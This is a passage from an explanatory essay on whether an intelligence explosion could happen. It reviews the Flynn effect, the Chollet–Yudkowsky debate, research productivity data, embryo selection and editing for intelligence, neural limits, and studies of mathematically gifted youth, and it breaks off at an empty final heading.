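In his blog post *When Is “Soon”?*, Hanson describes the speed-up as the whole of civilisation changing faster, rather than one machine in a basement suddenly outgrowing everybody. Our descendants would live faster lives with shorter gaps between generations, and 300 years would contain as much change as the last 100,000. People with biological brains would have trouble keeping up. At 25 years each, 100,000 years contain 4,000 generations, and fitting them into 300 years would leave about 27 days for each. Hanson's scenario therefore seems to need minds that mature much faster than children do, although some cultural change can happen within a generation because adults learn too.

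### What happened to the Flynn effect?

Chalmers's figure of 90 points was generous to Hanson because it depends on scores continuing to rise. In *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, Pietschnig and Voracek (2015) combined results from 31 countries and found an average rise of about 2.8 points a decade between 1909 and 2013, close to Hanson's figure. They also found that the gains had shrunk in recent decades.

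Intelligence test scores have fallen in some places. In *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018) found that the scores of Norwegian military conscripts rose up to the men born in the mid-1970s and declined among those born later. The same rise and fall appeared between brothers, so a change in which families had more children can't explain it. In *Looking for Flynn effects in a recent online U.S. adult sample*, Dworak, Revelle and Condon (2023) found that Americans' scores fell on verbal reasoning and two kinds of pattern puzzle but rose on mentally rotating shapes. Their subjects were volunteers on a website, so the results may partly reflect who chose to take the test.

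The Norwegian result suggests that the environment people grow up in can raise scores substantially without genetic change, and can lower them again. It provides no evidence of a feedback loop in which higher scores in one generation cause higher scores in the next. If better food and longer schooling produced most of the rise, the rise would end once nearly everyone had both, like the one-time gains on Sotala's list of digital advantages.

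### Does intelligence live in civilisation?

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras neural network library, gives culture a much larger role. In a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, he argued that most human intelligence is outside the brain, in books, tools and institutions. He wrote that civilisation has long been improving itself at a roughly linear pace, and that better brains would not change that. Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he had helped to found.

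Chollet starts by denying that there is such a thing as general intelligence. He appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats chance when one averages over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that this average is dominated by problems with no pattern to find, and the real world is full of patterns. He illustrates this with a rule for predicting a coin of unknown bias, known as Laplace's rule of succession. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, it puts the probability that the next toss is heads at

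$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}.$$

After four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule gives tails one chance in six. The rule adapts to a coin with any bias, so it is more general than a rule that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance. A person is more general still and would notice if heads and tails alternated, which Laplace's rule can't detect. This is a good answer, because greater-than-human intelligence only needs to be better at the problems that actually arise.

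Chollet also argues that surroundings limit what any brain can do, including a superhuman one. His evidence is that people with exceptional IQs don't take over the world or solve its outstanding problems, and that children who grow up in the wild never acquire language. Yudkowsky objects that human brains differ very little from one another. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than average or ten thousand times faster, so his career is little evidence of what such a brain could do. Likewise, the limits of the cleverest chimpanzee don't show that humans can't reach the Moon. Yudkowsky adds that brains evolved to depend on human company because it was reliably present, so wild children's failure to acquire language doesn't show how much of intelligence comes from that company.

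AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample to the claim that a mind can't outdo a long cultural tradition by itself. In three days, without studying any human games, it surpassed everything people had learned about Go. That refutes the claim, but Go has fixed rules and an exact score, so the program could practise millions of times inside a computer. Scientists often have to wait for real-world results. Yudkowsky sees no sharp distinction between learning Go this way and learning to do science, though he admits that someone could argue for one.

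Chollet also argues that no person could build an AI alone, because civilisation does it over a long time, and that no single AI will be able to build a better one either. Yudkowsky replies that this assumes a general rule that one agent can't get much further than civilisation has, and that chess computers have already broken this rule. He also cites a 1999 internet game in which the world chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands who voted on their moves. In a note to his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky had reported that Kasparov apparently read the team's discussions during the game, which weakened the evidence "substantially", but he left this out of his reply to Chollet.

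Chollet and Yudkowsky disagree most directly about whether brains hold research back. Chollet says brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster while their computers stay the same, and guesses that progress might then be fifty times faster. His number is invented, but Chollet's claim seems to require that there would be no gain at all, which is hard to believe.

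Finally, Chollet points out that feedback loops are common and don't explode. Better robots make better robots, and larger empires can conquer more land, until something else in the system limits growth. Yudkowsky replies that loops run at very different speeds, and that the world economy has grown exponentially because people find ways around shortages. But he makes a large concession by broadly agreeing that science has advanced at a steady pace in recent times, and he blames human bureaucracies for it.

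Chollet's description of civilisation as a self-improving system still stands after this exchange, as does his evidence that recent scientific progress has not been explosive. But this doesn't support his conclusion about every other kind of mind, because he never shows that the pace of science is due to something all minds share. Yudkowsky doesn't show that an explosion will happen, and says he is only judging Chollet's arguments. Chollet also observes that researchers need more years of training as knowledge grows. Yudkowsky answers that machines need not have this problem, which Thorstad partly concedes.

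### More researchers, less progress from each

Economists have measured the slowdown that both men accept. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as research effort multiplied by the productivity of that effort. It measures effort as research spending divided by a skilled worker's wage, which gives roughly the number of researchers the money could hire.

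Computer chips are their best-known case and the source of the semiconductor figure that Thorstad cites. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, so the percentage growth rate hardly changed. Over the same period, research effort rose eighteenfold. Each researcher therefore produced an eighteenth as much percentage growth by the end, which means productivity halved about every ten years. For the United States economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues found that research effort had risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41.

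The decline is in percentage growth per researcher. If transistor counts doubled every two years, a chip in 2014 had about three million times as many transistors as one in 1971, so each researcher in 2014 was adding far more transistors than a predecessor had. This difference between percentage and absolute growth is partly why Chollet calls the same history linear and Yudkowsky calls it exponential. Chollet has in mind how much important understanding science adds, and Yudkowsky the size of the economy.

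Falling productivity does not by itself rule out an explosion either. In the growth model, an eighteenfold rise in effort for a three-millionfold rise in transistors implies that $\lambda/\beta$ is about 5, well above the threshold of 1. Chip design got harder, but much more slowly than chips got better. If the researchers had improved in proportion to the chips, the model would have given explosive growth, but they didn't, because better chips do not improve their designers' brains.

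Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2025) challenge the figures for the whole economy in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They followed the patents of American firms over 46 years and found that patents per researcher had risen, while the link between patents and a firm's growth had stayed fairly stable. On their account, growth has slowed for reasons that have little to do with patenting. Patents are a doubtful measure of ideas. Chollet (2012), in *The Singularity is not coming*, had already dismissed patent counts because they reflect how many people work in a field, though that objection has less force against patents per researcher. The challenge matters less for chips, where Bloom and colleagues could measure directly what the research achieved.

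### Are the problems hard, or are the researchers limited?

Productivity may be falling for a reason that would affect any mind, an explanation Thorstad mostly accepts. Chollet's 2012 post has a simple simulation of this. A new field contains 100 possible discoveries, each with a random importance and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one after another with 100 units of effort each, and each picks the most valuable set of remaining discoveries that she can make with that effort. On average, the first achieves 801 points of importance, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet admits that he has no data to support the model.

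He then applies the same idea to an AI that improves itself. He assumes that each discovery speeds up the search for the next but is less important than the last by a constant factor. Progress then slows towards zero unless the AI gets exponentially growing resources. The assumption guarantees this result, as it does in Chalmers's example of gains that halve each time. The first three figures from the simulation don't fit a constant factor very well, because importance falls by 61 per cent from the first researcher to the second and by only 21 per cent from the second to the third.

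Returns could also diminish without ever reaching zero. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy considers a mind whose intelligence grows at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence. After time $T$, its intelligence is about $T \log T$, so its growth is barely faster than linear. The post calls it very plausible that designing machines has diminishing returns like those in chess.

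The other explanation is that research has slowed because the researchers' brains have stayed the same. Yudkowsky thinks science gains surprisingly little from extra people, and he lists several possible reasons. Scientists have to pass on ideas in speech and writing, and others must redo much of the thinking. Students spend years learning what their teachers already know. Older scientists may resist a new theory until they retire. He also suggests that an organisation may have room for only one to five "heroes", and that everyone else stops trying because they see no credit left to win, though he concedes that this isn't overwhelmingly plausible. Machines that could copy what they had learned would avoid some of these problems. But he also considers that discoveries may have to come one after another, in which case adding machines would help little more than adding people does.

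The historical figures can't separate these explanations because they show the effect of hiring more researchers of roughly the same kind, not of making each researcher several times more able. Chollet's simulation has the same limitation. It gives every researcher exactly 100 units of effort, so it can't show how quickly a field would advance if each generation had twice as many units as the last. The explanations are also compatible. The discoveries in his simulated field eventually run out for everyone, but a more able researcher would make more of them before then.

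The Flynn effect does not clearly show whether raising intelligence speeds up research. IQ scores rose for much of the 20th century while research productivity fell, so if the rise made scientists better at research, it was not enough to offset the growing difficulty of the problems. But research also employed a growing share of the population over that period, so the average scientist may not have become more able even though the average person scored higher.

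## Could biological brains be improved in a repeating cycle?

Culture has left the brain largely unchanged, so one way to speed up improvement would be to change the brain. Parents can already choose among embryos, doctors have edited the genes of living patients, and surgeons have put electrodes into brains. For an intelligence explosion, each improvement to the brain would have to help produce the next one quickly.

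### Pearce's biointelligence explosion

In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, the philosopher David Pearce makes the most ambitious case that living brains could be improved in a repeating cycle. He thinks germline engineering, which changes eggs, sperm or embryos so that children inherit the change, would eventually lead to superintelligence. But he expects this to take hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, so he doesn't count it as an explosion. The explosion he describes depends on somatic editing, which changes the cells of a person who is already alive.

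Pearce expects "biohackers" to rewrite their own genes later this century, starting with single genes and moving on to hundreds. They would use stem cells to grow new neurons and reshape their skulls to make room for them. They would then use their larger brains to plan the next enlargement. Software would handle most of the detail, so only a few biohackers would need to understand the three billion letters of human DNA. Smarter people would also write better software. In the growth model, a biological lineage falls behind mainly because each generation has to grow up, but Pearce's biohackers would avoid that wait by modifying themselves as adults.

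Joe Tsien and his colleagues gave mice extra copies of the gene for NR2B, part of a receptor that neurons use in learning. The mice learned better but were also more sensitive to pain. Pearce gives the example of a person who makes the same change and then adds a variant of a second gene, SCN9A, to dull the pain. That variant might need a correction too. This becomes harder to manage as edits accumulate, because 100 edits contain 4,950 pairs that could interact, and far more groups of three.

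Pearce admits that randomised trials of such changes in long-lived humans would take decades. Well-controlled trials might be impossible, because everyone except an identical twin is genetically unique, and ethics committees would probably reject most proposals. He expects biohackers to go ahead without trials or ethics approval. If an edit improved learning within months, a reckless biohacker could quickly move on to the next one, but she wouldn't know what the first edit would do to her decades later. Thousands of people trying different combinations without controls would also struggle to work out which edits had helped.

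He suggests testing edits in a computer first, perhaps a quantum computer. Simulating a few proteins might catch some mistakes, but finding out whether the edited brain thinks better would require a simulation that thinks, which would be close to a whole brain emulation. Its owners could then have the simulated brain do research, and the explosion would no longer depend on the living brain.

Chalmers agrees that enhanced people might find genetic, surgical, pharmacological or educational methods of enhancement that nobody could find today. But he suspects that enhancement with a biological core is "at best a first stage" in an intelligence explosion. Neurons are slow, and the brain's architecture may limit what it can do, so at some point designers would replace the biological core or build something else. Pearce's view is closer to this than it may seem. He also expects people to have chips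 in their heads, and he calls the contrast between biological and artificial superintelligence convenient but possibly simplistic. Chalmers classes people with computer implants as artificial, so some of Pearce's biohackers would meet his definition of AI+. They disagree over whether the biological part would keep driving improvement or start to limit it.

### Choosing among embryos

Researchers know much more about the germline route. Its simplest form is embryo selection, which some parents already use. During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors fertilise several eggs in a laboratory and implant one of the embryos. Before choosing, they can take a few cells from each embryo, read the DNA and calculate a polygenic score. To build a score for intelligence, geneticists compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people and look for variants that are slightly more common in those who do well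 on tests. An embryo's score is a count of its favourable variants, with more weight on those more strongly associated with test results.

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated how much embryo selection could raise IQ, assuming that the genetic potential of one couple's embryos varies with a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points, half the figure for the whole population. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their paper, describes a simulation of 10 million couples in which the best of two embryos was about 4 points above the average, the best of ten 11.5 points and the best of 1,000 about 24.

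Choosing from 1,000 embryos instead of ten only doubles the gain. An eleventh embryo has one chance in eleven of being the best, while a 1,001st has about one chance in a thousand, and even then it will usually beat the previous best by very little.

These figures assume that somebody can read each embryo's genetic potential accurately, which nobody can. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, tried it with a real score. They took the DNA of 919 young Greek men, paired them at random as if they were couples, and simulated the embryos each pair would have. The score explained 4.3 per cent of the variation in the men's test results. They found that the average gain is roughly

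$$0.77\,\sigma\, r\,\sqrt{\ln n},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the trait (15 points for IQ), $r^2$ is the share of the variation that the score explains, and $n$ is the number of embryos. Because $r$ is a square root, a score has to explain four times as much of the variation to double the gain. The number of embryos matters even less, since it enters as the square root of a logarithm.

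In the simulations, choosing the highest-scoring embryo gained about 3 points with ten embryos and 2.5 with five, the typical number from an IVF cycle. The table compares the two sets of assumptions, using the exact average for the best of $n$ draws from a bell curve.

| Number of embryos | Gain if genetic potential can be read accurately | Gain with a score that explains 4.3 per cent |
|---|---|---|
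| 2 | 4.2 points | 1.2 points |
| 5 | 8.7 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 7.1 |

Karavani and colleagues estimate that selecting from 1,000 embryos gives only 1.7 times the gain of selecting from ten. This matches their approximate square-root formula. The exact ratio is 2.1, so they slightly overstate how quickly returns diminish.

Individual children would also vary widely around the average gain. Karavani and colleagues considered average parents who use a better score, one that explains 15 per cent of the variation in IQ, to choose among ten embryos. The selected child would have an expected IQ of 106, but 95 per cent of such children would fall between 88 and 125, and about one in four would be below the population average. They also studied 28 large families with grown children. The child with the best score for height was the tallest in only a quarter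 of these families.

### How good are the scores now?

A score partly reflects factors other than the embryo's own biology. Variants can be more common among high scorers because of their ancestry, or because parents who carry them provide a different home. Embryos of the same couple share their ancestry and future home, so scores are worse at telling siblings apart than strangers, according to Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, a guide from the group behind the 2019 study. Scores are also considerably less accurate for people without European ancestry. According to an article from UC Davis, scores explain about 15 per cent of the variation in years of education among unrelated white Americans and about 5 per cent among siblings.

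Estimates of what a perfected score could do have fallen accordingly. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, the pseudonymous researcher Gwern used data from 2016 and 2017 to calculate that a score using all common variants might gain 9 points from ten embryos. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, an essay by a critic of the industry, puts the upper limit at 6. Some newer results are more favourable. Developers of a score that underlies a commercial product report that, within families, it has an association of about 0.45 with general ability after correcting for the unreliability of short tests, which would imply a gain of about 7 points from ten embryos. The developers have an interest in the result, but they tested the score among siblings, which is the right comparison.

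Real patients would gain less than any of these figures. Some embryos don't survive freezing and others fail to implant, so parents may have to use their second or third choice. When Gwern allowed for these losses in two groups of IVF patients, using the best score available in 2016, the expected gain fell to 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other.

No selected child has yet grown old enough to test any of this directly. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, calls polygenic screening experimental and notes that most of the evidence comes from models. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing* used real embryos but tested scores for breast cancer. Choosing by score instead of by the usual grading of embryo quality typically changed the chosen embryo's ranking by only 10 to 12 points, and the study does not support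 using the scores by themselves in routine care. Companies sell polygenic scores anyway, and Mother Jones (2026) reports that the American firm Nucleus will screen embryos for IQ for a few thousand dollars on top of the cost of IVF. A spokesman for a rival, Herasight, told the magazine that it is "borderline nonsense" to look at an embryo's predicted IQ on its own.

Ordinary embryo selection would be a very weak driver of an intelligence explosion. If every couple in a country chose the best of ten embryos and gained 3 IQ points each time, the average would rise by 3 points in 25 years. The Flynn effect raised average IQ by about that much per decade without any deliberate effort. A rise of 90 points, enough to bring the average person roughly level with the few cleverest people alive today, would take 30 generations, or 750 years. Even at 11.5 points a generation, it would take about 200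 years.

### Several generations in a dish

The wait between generations accounts for most of those centuries, and iterated embryo selection would remove most of the waiting. Carl Shulman first described it in 2009 while working with MIRI, and MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) singles it out as possibly the only way of enhancing people, apart from brain emulation, with very large effects. The procedure has four steps:

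1. Make a batch of embryos, read their DNA and keep the ones with the highest scores.
2. Take stem cells from those embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm, which Shulman and Bostrom thought might take six months or less.
3. Cross the new eggs and sperm to make another batch of embryos.
4. Repeat until the scores are high enough, then implant embryos from the last batch.

Ten rounds of six months each would take five years. If every round gained 11.5 points, as in the best-of-ten simulation, the final embryos would be 115 points above the first. With today's gain of 3 points per round, they would be 30 points above. Both figures assume that embryos differ as much in round ten as in round one, which they probably wouldn't. Crossing relatives makes embryos more alike and brings harmful recessive variants together. Shulman and Bostrom say that breeders would need either a large supply of donors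 or to use much of the selection to remove those variants. The resulting children would be less closely related to the people who raised them, which might discourage parents.

The technique doesn't work in humans yet. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* identifies the second step, making eggs and sperm from stem cells, as the main technical barrier. In 2016, Japanese biologists reported healthy mouse pups from eggs they had grown from stem cells. Gwern's survey describes steady progress with rats and mice and some with human cells, but he expected iterated selection to take more than ten years and perhaps decades. Biologists would have to make working eggs reliably, round after round, without letting defects build up. He estimated that the first optimised embryos would cost between 1 million and 100 million dollars, with a question mark after each number. He also compares the technique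 to human cloning, which people expected long ago but which, as far as anyone knows, has never happened.

Iterated embryo selection amounts to one very large improvement, designed with present knowledge. All ten rounds rely on a score that geneticists worked out beforehand from data on ordinary people. The embryos in the middle rounds never think, learn or take a test, so they contribute nothing to the research. The first improved minds that could design another improvement would be the children from the last round.

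### Editing an embryo directly

Selection can only use variants that the parents or donors already carry. Editing could add others. It could also work on a single embryo, whereas selection needs several to choose from (Gwern 2016, *Embryo editing for intelligence*). The best-known editing tool is CRISPR, which finds a chosen stretch of DNA and lets biologists change it. Making many such changes at once is called multiplex editing. Biologists would first have to identify variants that cause differences in intelligence. They would then make an editing tool for each one, put the tools into an embryo or stem cells, and check the DNA for mistakes before going further.

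The first step, identifying which variants to change, is hard because a polygenic score can include a variant that has no effect itself but is usually inherited with one that does. Changing the variant in the score would then achieve nothing.

A simplified model gives an idea of how many edits a large gain would need. Suppose 10,000 places in the genome affect intelligence, each with a better and a worse version that are equally common, and that together they account for half of the variation in IQ. Everyone has two copies of each place, or 20,000 copies in all. If replacing one worse copy with the better version adds $a$ points, then

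$$20{,}000 \times \frac{a^2}{4} = \frac{15^2}{2}, \qquad a = 0.15.$$

A hundred perfect edits would add about 15 points. The edits would have to be very nearly perfect, because if each had a 1 per cent chance of doing serious damage, only 37 per cent of embryos would escape it. In the model, an average person has 10,000 copies of the worse version, and replacing all of them would add 1,500 points.

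Nobody has come close to editing on this scale. According to Mother Jones, the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited in one gene, CCR5, to make them immune to HIV. Nobody has independently confirmed his claim. In early 2025, doctors in Philadelphia used a custom form of CRISPR to treat an infant, KJ Muldoon, whose liver could not clear ammonia from his blood. Researchers had studied the faulty gene since the 1970s, and the treatment changed only his liver cells. Gwern judged in his survey that editing didn't scale beyond a few changes at a time. He has since marked his separate notes on editing as obsolete, mainly because of a 2025 paper by Peter Visscher and colleagues on editing many variants at once.

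### Drugs, implants and gene therapy for adults

A method that worked on adults would speed up a biological intelligence explosion the most, but the evidence for such methods is the weakest. *SRG 4*, from an online reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, summarises his view that better nutrition brings modest gains and that drugs are probably not very promising. It also relays an informal guess by Gwern, who would not rule out a gain of 3 IQ points from creatine, a cheap food supplement. Even if creatine does have that effect, repeating the treatment would not add another 3 points. A participant in the discussion put the benefit of treating iodine deficiency at 3 or 4 points, but people who already get enough iodine would not see that gain.

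Brain implants have done more for patients than for healthy people. They relieve the symptoms of Parkinson's disease and have let paralysed people communicate and control robot arms. Bostrom doubts that they will lead to superintelligence, because the surgery carries substantial risks, eyes and hands are already good at getting information in and out, and the brain is probably limited by how well it processes that information. He also thinks people couldn't download knowledge from one another, since each brain stores concepts in its own way.

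Pearce's explosion depends on somatic gene editing, but his example of a gene that improves learning comes from mice that had extra copies of it from the start of life. An adult's brain has already developed, so an edit that would have changed how it grew may come too late. The treatment would also have to reach a large share of the brain's neurons, whereas KJ Muldoon's doctors needed to reach only his liver.

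### Would a second cycle work as well as the first?

Suppose biologists solve the problems of iterated selection or multiplex editing, and the first enhanced children grow up to have IQs 100 points higher than their parents'. An intelligence explosion would then depend on whether these people could produce a similar gain in the next generation.

On the model of 10,000 places, they would not run out of variants soon, because a gain of 100 points uses up fewer than 700 of the 10,000 possible replacements. Nautilus' *Super Intelligent Humans Are Coming* puts the potential at more than 1,000 IQ points, although it adds that IQ scores may not be meaningful in that range. It notes that breeders have shifted some animal and plant populations by as much as 30 standard deviations. Broiler chickens have more than quadrupled in size since 1957.

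Such estimates assume that the effects of variants add up, however many a person has. Height shows why this can't hold indefinitely. It is also the sum of many small genetic effects, with a standard deviation of about 6 centimetres among men. The 1,500 points in the model are 100 standard deviations, which for height would make a man nearly 8 metres tall, and his bones would give way long before he reached that size. Nobody knows where the equivalent limit lies for intelligence, or what would fail first. The chickens suggest that, at least for some traits, the limit could be far from the present average.

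Chicken breeders could also weigh the birds in every generation and adjust their choices, an advantage that designers of people would lack. Embryo scores are based on data from people of ordinary intelligence, so they can't be used to tell which variants still help, or start to do harm, in someone 100 points above the average. To find that out, geneticists would have to test a great many people at that level. Karavani and colleagues relied on data from 234,569 people for a score that explained 4.3 per cent of the variation. The second cycle might therefore have to wait until a large enhanced population had grown up. Enhanced scientists might shorten the wait by working out what the genes do instead of relying on statistics, but this would require a kind of understanding that nobody has today.

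Some variants would also have harmful effects. Carmi Lab notes that a genetic tendency towards higher IQ is associated with a higher risk of anorexia and autism. A small increase in risk may be acceptable for a gain of 3 IQ points, but nobody can tell how large the risk would be after a gain of 100. Selecting against several diseases at once would reduce this danger but would also weaken selection for intelligence.

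One member of the reading group rewrote Good's definition with "person" in place of "machine", so that an ultraintelligent person could improve people and set off an explosion. Another replied that someone with a far higher IQ than the mathematician John von Neumann would still lack the time and memory to become an expert in every field. A third said that an ultraintelligent wasp might outdo all other wasps at everything and still be unable to build a simple computer. These replies suggest that one brilliant child would not be enough to start a biological explosion, though a group of enhanced people might be, since they could divide the work.

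### What limits a brain made of neurons?

Genetic methods are limited by what neurons can do. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* collects evidence that neurons are close to some physical limits.

The obvious improvement is a bigger brain, but it would use much more energy. The brain makes up 2 per cent of a person's weight and uses 20 per cent of the energy the body uses at rest. If a brain ten times as large used the same energy per gram, a person at rest would need 2.8 times as much food. Our ancestors could hardly have found that much, but a rich society could supply it, so energy supply looks like a weaker limit for a designer than it was for natural selection. Removing the heat might be harder than supplying the energy.

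Distance is a harder problem. Neurons send signals along fibres called axons, which have to be longer in a larger brain. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but doubling the width doubles the energy used and adds only about 40 per cent to the speed. In a brain twice as wide, signals would have to travel twice as fast to keep the delay constant, so the axons would have to be about four times as thick and use four times the energy. The thicker axons would also take up more space, pushing the parts of the brain further apart and lengthening the axons again.

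Packing smaller neurons closer together would avoid this, and is part of what sets primates apart. A rodent brain scaled up to 100 billion neurons in the usual way for rodents would weigh 45 kilograms, while a human brain weighs 1.4. But axons can't get much thinner than the thinnest in human brains. Neurons produce signals by opening channels, and heat sometimes opens one by accident. In a thick axon, the other channels counteract its effect. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, and his colleagues calculated that when an axon is 150 to 200 nanometres across, one accidental opening can set off a false signal. The brain's thinnest axons probably produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100.

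Laughlin doubts that any of this is a hard limit like the speed of light. He expects each addition to the brain to bring less benefit than the last. The article deals mainly with what evolution could do from where it started, and designers would have more freedom. For instance, they might rearrange the brain's long-distance connections, since people with more direct paths between brain areas tend to score higher on IQ tests. Jan Karbowski, a neuroscientist in Warsaw, still expects that improving one property of a brain will tend to make another worse.

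Enhanced people could be far more intelligent than anyone alive without breaking any physical law. But these limits make it hard to believe that brains made of neurons could keep improving at the same rate over many cycles.

### Limits that people could lift

Some of the present obstacles are legal. Mother Jones reports that the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Australia all prohibit editing embryos for reproduction. China also prohibits it, and a court there sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison. However, Chinese regulations issued in 2025 may allow some work on reproductive cells under official supervision. The United States Congress also bars federal funding for research on embryo editing, so the research depends on private investors. Two American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, say they want only to prevent disease. A third, Bootstrap Bio,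 spoke openly about raising intelligence and has closed for lack of money. Choosing among embryos is much less restricted. It is legal in the United States, and an opinion article in Live Science (2026) calls the lack of regulation there troubling.

Even if the laws were repealed, the ethical objections would remain. Governments in the 20th century sterilised and murdered people in the name of better heredity, and many people fear a return to that thinking even when parents make the choices. Experiments on embryos also produce children, who didn't agree to take part. A careful programme would enhance a few children slightly and wait to see how they turned out before going further, which would make each cycle longer than biology requires.

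Suppose that a government ignored all of this and that iterated selection worked. The first researchers it produced would be ready after 30 years, five in the laboratory and 25 in childhood and education. If they were 90 points above today's average, biology would have roughly reached the threshold of AI+ within decades, as the extension premise requires. Each later group would take at least another 30 years. Changing the law would not shorten this much. Biologists might find a way to make children mature faster, but the children would still need years of education.

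## How much could superhuman biological minds accelerate research?

One generation of enhanced people could speed up science even if biologists never produced a second. Researchers 90 IQ points above today's average might cure diseases or prove hard theorems without learning anything about how to produce even more intelligent people. That would not be recursive self-improvement. An intelligence explosion would also require their research to produce better minds, whether biological or artificial.

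Nobody can observe superhuman biological minds at work, but people already differ a lot in ability, and psychologists have followed some of the most able from childhood into middle age.

### Do the ablest people do more science?

The psychologist Julian Stanley founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006) covers more than 5,000 participants in five groups. Four groups are people who did very well on tests at about 12 to 14. Most had scored in the top 3 per cent on an ordinary school test and then took the SAT, an American university entrance test meant for students four or five years older. Few had studied algebra, so the maths section tested their reasoning more than their schooling.

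The harder test also distinguished between children who had all scored near the maximum at school. IQs in the top 1 per cent run from about 137 to over 200, which is more than a third of the whole range of ability. The table shows what participants in three of the groups had achieved by age 33. Doctorates include law and medical degrees.

| Ability at about age 12 | People in the group | With a doctorate | Men with a doctorate in maths, computing, engineering or physical science |
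|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 2,188 | about 25% | 5.6% |
| Top 1 in 200 | 778 | over 30% | 13.1% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 501 | over 50% | 28.0% |

About 1 per cent of Americans earn a doctorate. The percentages for the ablest group cover only people who qualified by their maths score, few of whom were women.

Researchers recruited the three groups over about ten years, so the later ones may have had better opportunities. Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005), in *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths*, therefore compared people within the same group. They followed 1,243 boys and 732 girls from the top 1 per cent for 20 years. The top quarter had averaged 620 on the maths section and the bottom quarter 455. More of the top quarter than the bottom quarter later earned doctorates, high incomes or patents, or got permanent posts at leading universities.

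*Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* followed 1,586 people from the top 1 per cent for more than 25 years. Among people whose highest degree was at the same level, those with higher scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. This suggests that high scorers don't publish more only because their scores get them into doctoral programmes.

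These results are evidence against the popular idea that extra ability stops mattering above some threshold. Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, reviewed the research and found little support for this idea. Several of the studies that did report a threshold were small, and the thresholds they reported differed.

Ability is still only part of what makes a productive scientist. Wai and Brown cite a correlation of 0.19 between test scores and creative achievement in science across the general population, so scores account for less than 4 per cent of the variation. The true figure is probably higher, because most of the underlying studies relied on people's reports of their own achievements and left out gifted groups. But SMPY's results also show how much depends on other traits. Its fifth group consists of graduate students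 from top American science departments. By their mid-thirties, 26.6 per cent of them had patents, compared with 19 per cent of people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in maths at 12. The students had already chosen science and committed years to it, while many of the talented children became lawyers or doctors. According to a follow-up by Lubinski, Benbow and Harrison Kell, *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (2015), two of the groups had produced 7,572 refereed articles and 681 patents after four decades, but only 4.1 per cent of the participants had tenure at a major research university.

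### From talented children to superhuman researchers

SMPY offered fast-paced courses to the children it tracked, and spending a summer with ambitious classmates may partly explain their later success. The children also came from families and schools that entered them for a talent search, which may also have helped them. Comparing the top and bottom quarters of the same group reduces the effect of these influences but doesn't remove it, since the highest scorers may also have had the best schools or the most educated parents.

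Another programme, at Duke University, provides a partial check. *When lightning strikes twice* (Makel, 2016) reports on 259 people who were as gifted at 12 as SMPY's ablest group. By age 40, 37 per cent had doctorates and 9 per cent held patents. Both figures are lower than SMPY's but far above the population average.

Another problem is that people compete for many of these achievements. Leading universities have a limited number of posts, so a brilliant applicant who gets one keeps someone else out. The follow-ups show that abler people win more of these posts, but not how much more science gets done as a result.

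Economists have studied what happens to a field when it gains or loses exceptional people. When the Soviet Union collapsed, many of its mathematicians moved to the United States. George Borjas and Kirk Doran found that American mathematicians working in the same areas then published less, with no sign that total output had grown much. Pierre Azoulay and his colleagues studied fields in which an eminent life scientist had died early. The scientist's collaborators published less in the field afterwards, but outsiders published more, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Adding a few brilliant people to a field with a fixed number of jobs may therefore achieve less than their talents suggest. But a government that produced thousands of them would presumably also pay for more jobs.

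All of this evidence comes from within the human range. SMPY's most able group starts a little below four standard deviations above the mean. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets a goal of many people at seven standard deviations, or an IQ of about 205. On a bell curve, that is about one person in a trillion. Roughly 100 billion people have ever lived, so probably no one has ever reached that level.

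The trend can't simply be extended from four standard deviations to seven, partly because the share of people with a doctorate can't exceed 100 per cent and doesn't measure the value of their work. That share doubles from the first row of the table to the last, but the figures are consistent with someone at seven standard deviations doing twice as much as a leading scientist or a thousand times as much. A brain altered to score highly on tests might also lack the curiosity and persistence that often accompany high scores in the people studied.

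### Thinking and waiting

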